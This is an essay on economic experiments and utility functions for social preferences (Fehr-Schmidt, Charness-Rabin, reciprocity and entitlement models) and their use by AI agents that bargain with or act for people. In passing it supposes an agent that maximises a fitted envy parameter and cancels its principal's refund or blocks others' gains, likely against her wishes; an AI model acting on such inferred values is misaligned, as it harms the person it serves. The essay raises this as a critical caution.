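# Modelling human social preferences for AI agents that cooperate and bargain with people

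## The experiments, and what an AI agent would take from them

A person has a social preference when their utility depends on another person's payoff or on how that payoff came about. People who give money to a stranger, or give up money to punish a cheat, appear to have such preferences. Economists study these preferences largely by paying people to play short games, and they summarise the results in utility functions, formulas that assign a number to each way the money could be divided. Such formulas interest people who build AI agents. An agent that haggles over a price does better if it can predict which offers the other side will refuse. An agent that acts for somebody needs some account of what that person wants, including what they want for others.

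### Four games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, put the typical gift at around 20% of the money. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, found a much higher average of 4.3 units out of 10 (a unit was a dollar in the American sample). They analysed games that 7,236 people played online, in samples representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US. About half of the dictators gave exactly 5 units, and 9% gave nothing.

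In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts, and if she rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive sum, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest sum the rules permit. This reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected less often when their share was larger or the total was larger. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8.

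In the trust game, two players, a trustor and a trustee, each start with $10. The trustor sends any part of her money to the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then returns as much or as little as she likes. If the trustor sends all $10, the pair has $40 instead of $20, but the trustee holds all of it. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish trustor who expects that sends nothing. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, trustors sent 60% of their money on average, and trustees returned 34% of what they held.

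After a transfer of $5, the trustor has $5 and the trustee has $25. Many trustees returned either $5, which leaves the trustor no worse off than at the start, or $10, which leaves both with $15. The average return doesn't show this pattern. It was 37% of the $25, or a little over $9, so trustors who sent $5 gained money on average.

Kovacs and colleagues compare their averages with those of an earlier meta-analysis, in which trustors sent 50% and trustees returned 37%. The two studies seem to calculate the return rate differently. *Cultures of Kindness*, an early version of that meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, divides the amount returned by the tripled transfer alone, while Kovacs and colleagues also count the trustee's own starting $10. As a share of the tripled transfer alone, $9 returned after a transfer of $5 is about 60%, so the newer samples look a good deal more generous than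 the comparison suggests.

In the version of the linear public-goods game that Kovacs and colleagues describe, four players each have $10 and choose how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. Each dollar contributed therefore returns $1.60 to the group, of which the contributor gets 40 cents. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with $16. If nobody contributes, each keeps $10. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider ends with $22 and the others with $12 each. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy for a selfish player because it earns more than any alternative, whatever the others do. Many people contribute anyway when they play once. Fehr and Charness note that in games of several rounds, cooperation in the last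 round is often extremely low.

### Money, utility and belief

The selfish predictions above all assume that players care only about their own money, but this assumption is not part of the games' rules. Material payoff is the money or goods a player receives. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, and utility is a number that represents the ranking, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists, that game theory does not equate utility with money, so a player can be fully rational while giving money away. When everyone else contributes, free riding raises a player's material payoff from $16 to $22 but lowers the group's total from $64 to $58, so a player whose utility is the group's total will contribute.

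Fehr and Charness express the same distinction in symbols. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strategies of two players. The experimenter sets the material payoffs, π₁(s₁, s₂) and π₂(s₁, s₂). Another function, U₁(π₁, π₂), describes the first player's preferences over those payoffs. The experimenter does not know U₁ and hopes to learn it. If the first player is purely selfish, U₁ depends only on π₁.

A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation that could arise. In the ultimatum game, a responder's strategy lists a reply to each possible offer. Some experimenters ask for the whole plan in advance, which yields more data per person. Kovacs and colleagues, for example, had trustees state what they would return after each of the eleven possible transfers. Asking in advance can also change the answers. In the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, responders were less willing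 to accept an offer when they had to commit to a plan beforehand.

A player's beliefs about what others will do make some of her choices hard to interpret. A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 may care about fairness. Or she may be entirely selfish and believe that responders always accept $4 but accept $1 only half the time, in which case she expects to earn $6 by offering $4 and an average of $4.50 by offering $1. Her offer alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The responder's choice is easier to interpret because she has already seen the offer and doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

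The trustor's choice also reflects both preference and belief. Kovacs and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking people how much they expected to get back if they sent $5. Strict self-interest could explain only about 44% of the sending decisions. Another 27% of participants sent money while apparently expecting to break even, and about 29% of decisions seemed inconsistent with making money at all.

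Experimenters usually have people play once, against an anonymous stranger. This removes two selfish reasons for being nice, which are building a reputation and being repaid later. If a player still gives up money, concern for the other player is a more plausible explanation. Fehr and Charness cite experiments with stakes of up to $10,000 in which much of this behaviour persisted. They also concede that one-shot anonymous play may leave out important parts of social relations, though experimenters can add reputation or earned entitlements back in and study them under controlled conditions. The omission could matter a good deal for an AI agent that negotiates with the same supplier every month, because the standard design excludes repeated dealings with a known partner.

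### Predicting a person and acting for one

An agent could use a fitted utility function to predict what a counterpart, the person it is bargaining or cooperating with, will do. It could also use one to represent the values of its principal, the person or group it acts for. A function that predicts behaviour well does not necessarily represent the principal's values well.

Suppose a responder reliably rejects $2 out of $10 and reliably accepts $3. A function that counts her own money and subtracts 50 cents for every dollar by which the proposer is ahead of her fits both choices. The subtraction is the envy term of the Fehr-Schmidt function, a standard formula for inequality aversion. An offer of $2 leaves her $6 behind and scores 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the zero she gets by rejecting. An offer of $3 leaves her $4 behind and scores 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than zero. An agent bargaining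 against her can use the function to predict that she will accept $3.

An agent that manages her affairs might use the same function. If a refund scheme were about to pay her $2 and a stranger $8, and the agent could cancel both payments, it would do so, because the function ranks both of them getting nothing above this split. She may well be appalled. Perhaps she objected in the game to the proposer choosing to short-change her, and nobody chose to do that here. The function could predict her choices in the game without capturing her motive, because envy and resentment of the proposer would have led to the same choices. Even if her motive was envy, she might not want an agent to act on it.

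Both jobs matter in work on AI agents. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes a technique for the second job called preference inference, in which an agent estimates the reward function implicit in a person's behaviour and then maximises the estimate. Most of Clifton's questions about people in bargaining concern the first job. He wants to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation, such as destructive conflict or carried-out threats, among powerful AI systems and the people who use them. He argues that where people remain involved, their responses will determine how opportunities for cooperation and conflict turn out, and that people do not behave as standard theory predicts. They reject unfair splits in the ultimatum game, and in bargaining experiments they often settle on divisions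 that differ from those game theorists usually defend. He therefore thinks a behavioural game theory of humans and AIs may be a vital complement to theoretical analysis.

Clifton asks when people become convinced that an artificial agent will keep a commitment, and how that belief affects what they do. He also asks how much behaviour changes with the stakes, because he is concerned with catastrophes and laboratory sums are small. People in experiments tend to assume that their counterparts think fewer steps ahead than they do, but Clifton doubts that they would assume this of a computer they believed to be highly intelligent. He also worries that attitudes will shift as people get used to such machines, which would make evidence collected now out of date. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a broader programme for building agents that can cooperate, also calls for links with the behavioural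 sciences.

### Five premises

Using a function fitted to laboratory games to decide how an agent should treat people takes five steps, and each can fail separately. Nobody in this literature needs to believe that a few numbers from a laboratory are enough to decide this.

1. Choices in games reveal preferences. Thielmann and colleagues assert this outright: choices in economic games "express a preference", and because real money is at stake, pretending to be nicer than one is costs something. Fehr and Charness are more guarded. They take the standard games as good evidence that social preferences exist and as a poor tool for pinning down their exact properties. Other researchers doubt that the choices reflect lasting preferences at all.

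2. A function with few parameters captures those preferences. It has a lot to cover. Dictators give money up to help a stranger, while responders give money up to hurt one, so a single fixed weight on the other person's payoff cannot describe both. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, very unequal offers go through and rejections fall dramatically, as if everyone had turned selfish. Clifton himself warns that a tangle of decision-making heuristics, "not easily captured in a utility function", may govern systems that involve people.

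3. The parameters carry over to other situations. Between games the link is real but loose. Kovacs and colleagues found that giving in the dictator game predicted sending in the trust game better than anything else they measured, and it accounted for only about 12.5% of the variation. Some looseness is to be expected, since trusting also depends on beliefs and on attitudes to risk. Small changes of procedure matter too: Johnson and Mislin attribute about 40% of the variance in average sending, across 84 replications of the trust game, to differences in experimental protocol. A change of counterpart from person to machine is a larger step. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people held back from exploiting others even in anonymous one-shot bargaining, but leaves open whether their fairness norms would survive against non-human negotiators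 that may not share them.

4. The sample stands for the people served. The dictator game already gives reason for care, with a typical gift of 20% in the review by Fehr and Charness and 43% in the national samples. Part of that gap may come from procedure, because the participants in the national samples had just played a trust game and a public-goods game, both of which invite cooperation. An agent whose designers had fitted it to the lower figure would still have misjudged the people in those six countries, at least as they behaved that day.

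5. What people choose is what an agent should pursue. No experiment can establish this, since it is a claim about what agents ought to do. Preference inference builds it into the method, because the agent maximises whatever it has inferred.

An agent that takes the function as its goal needs all five, but one that only predicts its counterpart can manage without some of them. It can predict that an offer will be rejected whether the rejection expresses a preference or a regular habit, and it need not endorse what it predicts.

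## Utility functions over everyone's payoffs

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt tried to explain with a single formula why people share money in some games and behave selfishly in others. Their formula combines the envy term that explained why a responder refuses $2 out of $10 with a penalty for being ahead of others.

### The Fehr-Schmidt function

With two players, the first player's utility is

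U₁ = π₁ − α × max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β × max(π₁ − π₂, 0)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the players' material payoffs. Because max(…, 0) replaces negative differences with zero, at most one of the two penalties applies. The envy parameter, α, is the utility the player loses for each dollar she is behind, and the guilt parameter, β, is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. If α is 1 and β is 0.6, a split of $5 each is worth 5 to her. Getting $4 while the other player gets $6 is worth 4 − 2 = 2. Getting $6 while the other player gets $4 is worth 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, so she prefers an equal split to the larger share.

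Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. A player who is ahead and hands over a dollar loses $1 and shrinks her lead by $2, so she is indifferent at β = 0.5. At β = 1 she would be willing to burn a dollar to shrink her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up $1 if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $3 when α is 0.5, $2 when α is 1 and $1.25 when α is 4.

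Fehr and Schmidt also believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative. They leave these people out because including them would hardly change the theory's predictions for the games they study. That is a reasonable simplification for predicting a market price, but it doesn't help an agent whose counterpart is one of these people.

With n players, each player compares herself with every other player separately:

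Uᵢ = πᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] × Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] × Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over the other n − 1 players. Dividing by n − 1 stops inequality from mattering more simply because the group is larger. The player cares only about gaps between her own payoff and another player's.

To use the function, a modeller must decide whom people compare themselves with and what they regard as fair. Fehr and Schmidt choose the other participants and equal payoffs. They defend this choice for the laboratory, where people arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles by chance. The choice is less obvious outside the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study in which workers at firms without unions compared their pay only with that of colleagues in the same firm. The participants in their experiments also knew how everyone's payoff depended on everyone's choices, whereas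 a person haggling over a used car usually doesn't know what the dealer paid for it.

### Offers, gifts and common funds

Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share s of the money, where s is less than half. If she accepts, she gets s and the proposer gets 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting gives her a utility of zero, so she accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

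The smallest acceptable share is 0 for α = 0, 25% for α = 0.5, 33% for α = 1 and 44% for α = 4. It approaches half as α grows but never reaches it. A responder always accepts more than half, because β is below 1 and so the guilt of being ahead never outweighs the money. The responder who rejects $2 out of $10 and accepts $3 has a threshold between those two offers, so her choices fit any α between about 0.33 and 0.75, including the 0.5 used earlier.

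A dictator who gives away a share s of up to half is ahead by 1 − 2s. Her utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

When β is below 0.5, the number multiplying s is negative and she gives nothing. When β is above 0.5, each extra cent she gives makes her better off until the split is equal. She stops there because giving more would cost her money and leave her with less than the recipient. Dictators should therefore give nothing or half, and only people whose β is exactly 0.5 would choose anything in between.

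The data contradict this prediction. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept the contradiction and suggest letting the guilt penalty grow more steeply as the dictator's lead widens. A dictator would then keep giving until the guilt relieved by giving one more dollar mattered less to them than keeping it.

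In a public-goods game, each token contributed pays an amount a to every player, including the contributor, who therefore loses 1 − a in money. Everyone gets the same return from the fund, so players' payoffs differ only because their contributions differ. Each extra token a player contributes reduces her lead by one token over everyone who contributed more than she did. This reduces her guilt by at most β, which happens when she is ahead of everyone else. If a + β is less than 1, the reduction in guilt never makes up for the lost money, and contributing nothing is a dominant strategy. In the game described earlier, where each dollar returned 40 cents to the contributor, anyone with β below 0.6 would contribute nothing.

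A high β isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, the return is a = 0.5, and everyone has α = 1 and β = 0.6, so a + β = 1.1. If all four contribute everything, each gets 20. If one player kept her tokens instead, she would get 25 and the others would get 15. Her utility would be 25 − 0.6 × 10 = 19, so she prefers to contribute.

If one of the four is instead a selfish player who contributes nothing, the three contributors get 15 each and the free rider gets 25. A contributor is 10 behind one of the three other players, so her utility is 15 − 10/3, or about 11.7. If she stops contributing, she gets 20, the same as the free rider, and is 10 ahead of the two remaining contributors. Her utility is then 20 − (0.6/3) × 20 = 16, so she stops. The remaining two have even more reason to stop.

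Contributing a smaller amount doesn't solve the problem. For each token she withdraws, the contributor who gives least gains 0.5 in money and at least 0.33 from reduced envy of the free rider, and loses at most 0.4 from added guilt. The only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone, is therefore for everyone to contribute nothing. Fehr and Schmidt prove that with four players and a = 0.5, one player who is certain to free ride has this effect for any α and β within the model's limits.

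This matches how repeated public-goods games tend to end. Fehr and Schmidt tallied experiments with 1,042 participants and found that 73% contributed nothing in the final round. However, pure selfishness predicts the same result. The function also doesn't explain why contributions start higher and then fall, because it describes only where play settles.

A better test comes from an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which players saw each other's contributions and could then pay to reduce each other's payoffs. Selfish players would never pay for this, so they would contribute nothing, as in the ordinary game. But roughly 80% of participants contributed everything in the final round. The Fehr-Schmidt function can explain this through envy, which breaks up cooperation in the ordinary game but can enforce it when players are able to punish. A contributor with a high α will pay to bring a free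 rider down to her own level, and the threat makes free riding unprofitable. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that in this experiment one player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 could be enough to keep all four contributing.

### Why fair-minded people accept tiny offers

The drop in rejections when responders compete looks like selfishness, but the Fehr-Schmidt function predicts it with α and β unchanged.

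Fehr and Charness give an example with two responders, each of whom would refuse anything under 40% if she were the only responder, which corresponds to α = 2. The proposer offers 3%. If both accept, a random draw decides which of them gets the 3%, and if both reject, nobody gets anything. Let β be 0.6 and the total be 100.

Suppose one responder expects the other to accept. If she rejects, she gets 0, the proposer gets 97 and the other responder gets 3, for a utility of −100. If she accepts and wins the draw, she gets 3 and is 94 behind the proposer and 3 ahead of the other responder, for a utility of about −92. If she accepts and loses the draw, her utility is −100 again. Accepting is better on average, because rejecting doesn't stop the proposer from getting 97. If she were the only responder, rejecting would prevent that, and she would turn down the same 3%.

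If she expected the other responder to reject, she would reject too, because all three would then get nothing and her utility would be 0. Her choice therefore depends on what she believes her competitor will do, and Fehr and Charness report experimental evidence that such beliefs are a key driver of responders' behaviour. If even one selfish responder is sure to accept, all the others will accept too. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière with five responders per proposer, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth and last round, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

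Competition among proposers has a similar effect. When nine proposers bid for one responder in experiments in four countries, the responder ended up with almost everything within five or six rounds. A proposer who offers less because they dislike the unequal result loses to another bidder.

Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only when no competitor can punish the favoured side by destroying part of the gains. An employee can do this by working less hard, so Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods. An agent that inferred α from what people accept under competition would estimate it to be close to zero, and would then make one-to-one offers that the same people refuse.

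### Other functions

Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a function at about the same time in which a player cares about her own payoff and her share of the total:

Uᵢ = f(πᵢ, σᵢ), where σᵢ = πᵢ/(π₁ + … + πₙ).

For a given payoff to her, her utility rises with her share of the total until that share reaches 1/n, then falls. If the total is zero, her share counts as 1/n. With two players, this is very close to the Fehr-Schmidt function. With more players it differs, because only the others' combined payoff matters to her. Fehr and Schmidt object that this can't explain who gets punished in public-goods games. A contributor could raise her share just as much by taking a dollar from a fellow contributor as from a free rider, yet most of the people punished are free riders.

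In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote two-player utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight that depends on who is ahead:

U₁ = (1 − σ)π₁ + σπ₂ when the first player is behind, and
U₁ = (1 − ρ)π₁ + ρπ₂ when she is ahead.

This σ is a weight and has nothing to do with the share in the Bolton-Ockenfels function. A third parameter reduces both weights if the other player has misbehaved. Without it, the formula is the Fehr-Schmidt function in another notation, with σ = −α and ρ = β. The disagreement is about the sign of σ. For Fehr and Schmidt it is negative or zero, so a player who is behind never wants the other to get more. Charness and Rabin think it is typically positive but smaller than ρ: people want to help everyone, and those who have less most of all. (Fehr and Charness use the letter α for the weight σ, so a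 negative α in their review means envy.)

Charness and Rabin's version for any number of players shows where this would come from:

Uᵢ = (1 − λ)πᵢ + λ[δ × min(π₁, …, πₙ) + (1 − δ) × (π₁ + … + πₙ)]

The parameter λ measures how much the player cares about the group, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off player and the group's total. With two players and λ = δ = 0.5, the other player's payoff gets a weight of 0.4 when the first player is ahead and 0.2 when she is behind. If δ were 1, the weight when behind would be zero, because a Charness-Rabin player helps someone richer than herself only to increase the total.

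Andreoni and Miller used a function from consumer theory, the constant-elasticity function:

U₁ = [(1 − w)π₁ʳ + wπ₂ʳ]^(1/r)

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the other player's payoff, and r, which is at most 1, describes how the player trades off equality against the total payoff. At r = 1 the function is a weighted sum. As r falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller of the two payoffs counts.

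The difference shows up when the cost of giving changes. Suppose a dictator has $12 and the experimenter triples whatever she gives. A dictator with r = 1 and w = 0.5 wants the largest total and gives away all $12, while one who cares only about the smaller payoff gives $3, leaving both with $9. If the recipient instead gets only a third of what she gives, the first dictator gives nothing and the second gives $9, leaving both with $3. The second dictator therefore gives more when giving is less efficient.

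Psychologists often use social value orientation instead of a utility function. They ask people to choose repeatedly between options that each set a payoff for themselves and another person, and classify them by their choices. Cooperative people want the largest joint payoff, altruistic people want the most for the other person, and competitive people want the largest lead over them. Fehr and Charness point out that a person with one of these orientations either helps others or harms them, so the approach can't describe someone who gives money away in a dictator game but rejects low offers in an ultimatum game.

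The table shows which motives each approach can represent.

| Approach | Envy (paying to lower someone who is ahead) | Spite (paying to lower someone who is behind) | Altruism (paying to raise someone's payoff) | Concern for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr-Schmidt, original limits | Yes, α > 0 | No | Only towards someone who is behind, β > 0 | No |
| Fehr-Schmidt, any signs | Yes, α > 0 | Yes, β < 0 | Yes, α < 0 and β > 0 | Yes, α < 0 and β > 0 |
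| Bolton-Ockenfels | Yes, but not aimed at a particular person | No | Only from someone with more than an average share | No |
| Charness-Rabin welfare function | No | No | Yes, λ > 0 | Yes, λ > 0 and δ < 1 |
| Constant elasticity | No | No | Yes, w > 0 | Yes, clearest at r = 1 |
| Social value orientation | Only as part of "competitive" | Only as part of "competitive" | Yes | Yes, "cooperative" |

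In the second row, altruism and concern for the total have the same signs, and the literature has no agreed name for this combination. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, call it a concern for efficiency, while Fehr and Charness call it altruism. With two players, the two names may describe the same preference. A player who puts a weight of 0.8 on her own payoff and 0.2 on the other player's has the same utility as one who puts 0.6 on her own payoff and 0.2 on the total, so no choice over the two players' payoffs could show which description is right.

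### Tasks that separate the functions

Charness and Rabin argue that the older games could not separate inequality aversion from rival explanations. A responder who is angry with a proposer has only one way to hurt him, and it also makes their payoffs equal. So Charness and Rabin designed 29 simple games and had 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley play them for money. In the games described here, one person chose between two allocations.

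In one game, the chooser got 400 units either way and decided whether the other person got 400 or 750. A chooser with any positive α, however small, would prefer 400 each. Of 26 participants, 69% chose to let the other person have 750. This counts against widespread envy but doesn't establish generosity, because a selfish person would be indifferent between the two options. The remaining 31% chose equality, which Charness and Rabin regard as their best evidence for inequality aversion. An agent that treated a positive α as its principal's goal would choose equality every time in this game, blocking gains to other people that wouldn't reduce the principal's payoff.

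In another task, the chooser could give each person 400 units, or take 375 herself so that the other got 750. Half of 32 participants in Berkeley gave up the 25 units, as did 48% of 48 in Barcelona. No selfish or inequality-averse person would do this, since it lowers her own payoff and leaves her behind the other person. But it takes only a little benevolence. The other person gains 14 units for every unit given up, so a weight of 1/15 on the other's payoff is enough.

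People were much less willing to help when it meant ending up with less than the other person. When they could either take 700 and leave the other person 200, or take 600 each, 73% gave up the 100 units. When they could either take 600 and leave the other person 300, or take 500 and leave 700, only 33% did, although the sacrifice was again 100 and the benefit 400. Both sides of the debate can explain the drop. But under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on α and β, nobody should have made the second sacrifice. It is worthwhile only if 300β is greater than 100 + 200α. Since the limits require α to be at least as large as β, β would have to be above 1, which they rule out.

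Charness and Rabin then found that 97% of choices in these two-person tasks were consistent with the welfare preferences they proposed, 75% with inequality aversion and 68% with pure self-interest. A looser theory does well on this measure because it rules out fewer choices, so they also tested each theory on only the choices where it allowed a single answer. Their own theory was right in 54 of 62 cases, inequality aversion in 49 of 106 and self-interest in 132 of 206.

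That is a clear win, but only on these tasks. They acknowledge that their welfare preferences can't explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer, because these preferences never favour an outcome that is worse for both people. When they fitted the weights, the average weight on the payoff of someone who was ahead was close to zero. They also note that Fehr and Schmidt needed only 40% of people to dislike inequality, which their own results arguably allow.

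Engelmann and Strobel made a related criticism in 2004 using groups of three. According to Fehr and Charness, about 380 economics and business undergraduates chose among allocations that always paid the chooser the same amount, so self-interest played no part. Adding a third person can separate motives that two-person tasks confound. In an invented example, the chooser always gets 8, and the other two get 20 and 3, 14 and 6, or 8 and 5. The first option has the largest total, the second is best for the worst-off person, and the third has the least inequality by the Fehr-Schmidt measure. In the experiments, the total and the worst-off person's payoff both mattered a good deal, while inequality aversion appeared to play no significant role.

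Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that the result depended on who had taken part. They found that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to more equality, while students of other subjects and junior employees of banks and other financial firms mostly preferred more equality. This is a good reply to the claim that people in general don't care about equality. But the Fehr-Schmidt function still doesn't describe the economics students well, and an agent would still need to know which sort of person it was dealing with. The average estimates of α and β across the 40 articles that Nunnari and Pozzi reviewed are both positive, as inequality aversion requires.

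Another of Charness and Rabin's tasks poses a problem that a different sample may not solve. The chooser could take 200 units while the other person got 800, or leave both with nothing. The payoffs are proportional to those of a $2 offer in a $10 ultimatum game, but nobody has made an offer. The agent that could cancel the refund scheme faces the same choice. Anyone with α above one third should choose nothing for both, but none of the 36 participants did.

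Charness and Rabin interpret this result cautiously because their participants may have been unusually reluctant to destroy money. In two other games, the first player had given up an equal split before the chooser faced the same decision, yet only 9% of choosers in one game and 12% in the other left both players with nothing. But a function of payoffs alone must rank the 200–800 split against nothing for both in the same way, however the choice came about. If the same person refuses $2 from a proposer who chose to offer it but accepts $2 that nobody chose to offer, no values of α and β will fit both decisions.

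## Intentions, entitlements and norms

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), tested whether responders care about what a proposer could have offered instead. Each proposer chose between two ways to split 10 units, one of which was always 8 for himself and 2 for the responder. Responders rejected the 8/2 offer 44% of the time when the alternative was 5 each, but only 18% of the time when the alternative was also 8/2 and the proposer had no real choice, as Fehr and Charness report.

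### Intentions

The Fehr-Schmidt function gives the two 8/2 offers the same utility. A researcher who fitted it to one game would conclude that 44% of people have an α above one third, but fitting it to the other game would give 18%. Artificial players often have the same limitation. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024), players judge a split by comparing the shares with a fairness threshold, so they would treat both 8/2 offers alike.

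Other experimenters have replaced the first player with a random device. In an experiment by Offerman that Fehr and Charness describe, a person or a device made a choice that either helped or hurt the responder, who could then spend one unit to raise or lower the first player's payoff by four. After a hurtful choice, 83% of responders retaliated if a person had made it and 17% if the device had. After a helpful choice, 75% rewarded the first player if a person had made it and 50% if the device had, but with only 12 observations the gap could easily be chance. Charness found a similar asymmetry with wages. Workers made less effort after a low wage if an employer had chosen it, but after a high wage they made about the same effort either way.

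In 1993 Rabin proposed a utility function that includes intentions:

U₁ = π₁ + k × f̃₂ × f₁

Here f₁ is how kind the first player is to the second, and f̃₂ is how kind she believes the second player is being to her. Both are negative for unkind acts. The weight k ≥ 0 measures how much she cares about reciprocity. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, she gains utility by hurting someone who she thinks is trying to hurt her.

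A simplified version of Rabin's calculation measures kindness relative to the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs the proposer could have given the responder. If he could have offered 5 or 2, the midpoint is 3.5, so the kindness of offering 2, f̃₂, is −1.5. If 2 was all he could offer, f̃₂ is 0. With k = 2, and f₁ equal to −1 for rejecting and 0 for accepting, rejecting the deliberate offer is worth 0 + 2 × (−1.5) × (−1) = 3, more than the 2 units from accepting. When the proposer had no choice, rejecting is worth 0, so she accepts.

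The full model is harder to use because the responder's view of an offer depends on what she thinks the proposer expected her to do. If he expected her to accept 2, he was trying to get 8 for himself, but if he was sure she would reject it, he was giving up his own money to leave her with nothing. Her utility therefore depends on a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes.

Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended it to larger groups and to games in which players take turns. Falk and Fischbacher combined reciprocity with inequality aversion, so their model can account for the 18% who rejected an 8/2 split that nobody had chosen.

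These models are hard to estimate because a choice doesn't reveal the belief behind it. A responder who accepts an offer may not care about intentions (k = 0), or she may care a great deal and think the offer was friendly. A game can also have several equilibria, each with different beliefs that turn out to be correct. In the game with offers of 8/2 and 5/5, Rabin's model allows an equilibrium in which the proposer offers 8/2 knowing that the responder will reject it, because each expects hostility from the other. Fehr and Charness reasonably ask why anyone would make that offer, but to estimate k, a researcher still has to decide which equilibrium the participants were in.

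It would help to ask participants how kind they found an act, but Fehr and Charness complain that few experimenters have done so. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe hired people for a three-hour job advertised at €12. A surprise bonus of €7 raised productivity by 5%, while a thermos bottle worth €7 raised it by about 25%. Perhaps the workers saw the bottle, but not the money, as a kindness, but the experimenters did not ask them how kind they found either gift.

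Beliefs can be measured, and the measurements don't always support the theories that rely on them. In Stringhi (2026), a trustor could stop, which left both players with €4, or continue. If she continued, the trustee could share, which gave them €8 each, or take €11 and leave her nothing. A second version doubled the trustor's payoffs from stopping and sharing, to €8 and €16, and kept the trustee's payoffs the same. Trustors estimated how many of eight trustees would share, trustees guessed that estimate, and each correct answer earned 50 cents.

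Stringhi compared inequality aversion with guilt aversion, the theory that people lose utility when they disappoint others' expectations. Guilt aversion predicts more sharing in the second version, because a trustor who hoped for €16 has more to be disappointed about than one who hoped for €8. Inequality aversion predicts less, because sharing now leaves the trustee €8 behind the trustor. Sharing fell from 44% to 20%, and both sides' estimates of it fell too. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest estimated inequality aversion together with reciprocity in a representative Dutch sample, and found that inequality aversion tended to matter more than perceived intentions in the population as a whole.

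To use a reciprocity model, an agent would have to know which options each side had and how the person it was dealing with interpreted the choice among them. A buyer may accept a price rise that he thinks the supplier couldn't avoid, but reject the same rise if he thinks she is taking advantage of him. The agent can't determine from the price alone which he believes.

### Entitlements

In the games so far, the experimenter supplied the money and no player had earned a larger share of it. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007), 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school produced the money before dividing it. Each student received 300 kroner, about $50, and could invest 0, 100 or 200 in each of two games. The experimenters randomly chose whose investments to double and whose to quadruple. In each game, each student saw what both partners had invested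 and earned, then proposed how to divide the total. One randomly drawn proposal determined the payment.

The study considers three fairness ideals, or views of what each person is due. A strict egalitarian thinks both players should get half. A libertarian thinks each should get what she produced, even if part of it came from a lucky rate of return. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible only for their choices, and so thinks each should get a share of the total equal to her share of the investment.

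Suppose the first player invests 200 at the high rate and produces 800, while the second invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. The strict egalitarian gives the first player 500 of the 1,000 kroner and the libertarian gives her 800. She made two thirds of the investment, so the liberal egalitarian gives her 667. The table shows her share in this case and three others.

| First player's investment | Second player's investment | Total | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
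|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |
| 100, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 100, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 800 | 400 | 267 | 400 |

Inequality aversion can give another answer. Fehr and Charness equalise the players' payoffs after subtracting what each spent on investing. In the first case, the first player gets 550 and the second gets 450, which repays the extra 100 the first player invested but gives her no share of the return on it.

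People also differ in how much they care about doing what they think is fair. With the money term scaled to 1, the utility function that Cappelen and colleagues use is

U = y − b × (y − m)²/(2X)

where y is the amount the student keeps, m is the amount she thinks she is due, X is the total and b is the weight she puts on fairness. Her best choice is to keep m + X/b, or everything if that comes to more than X.

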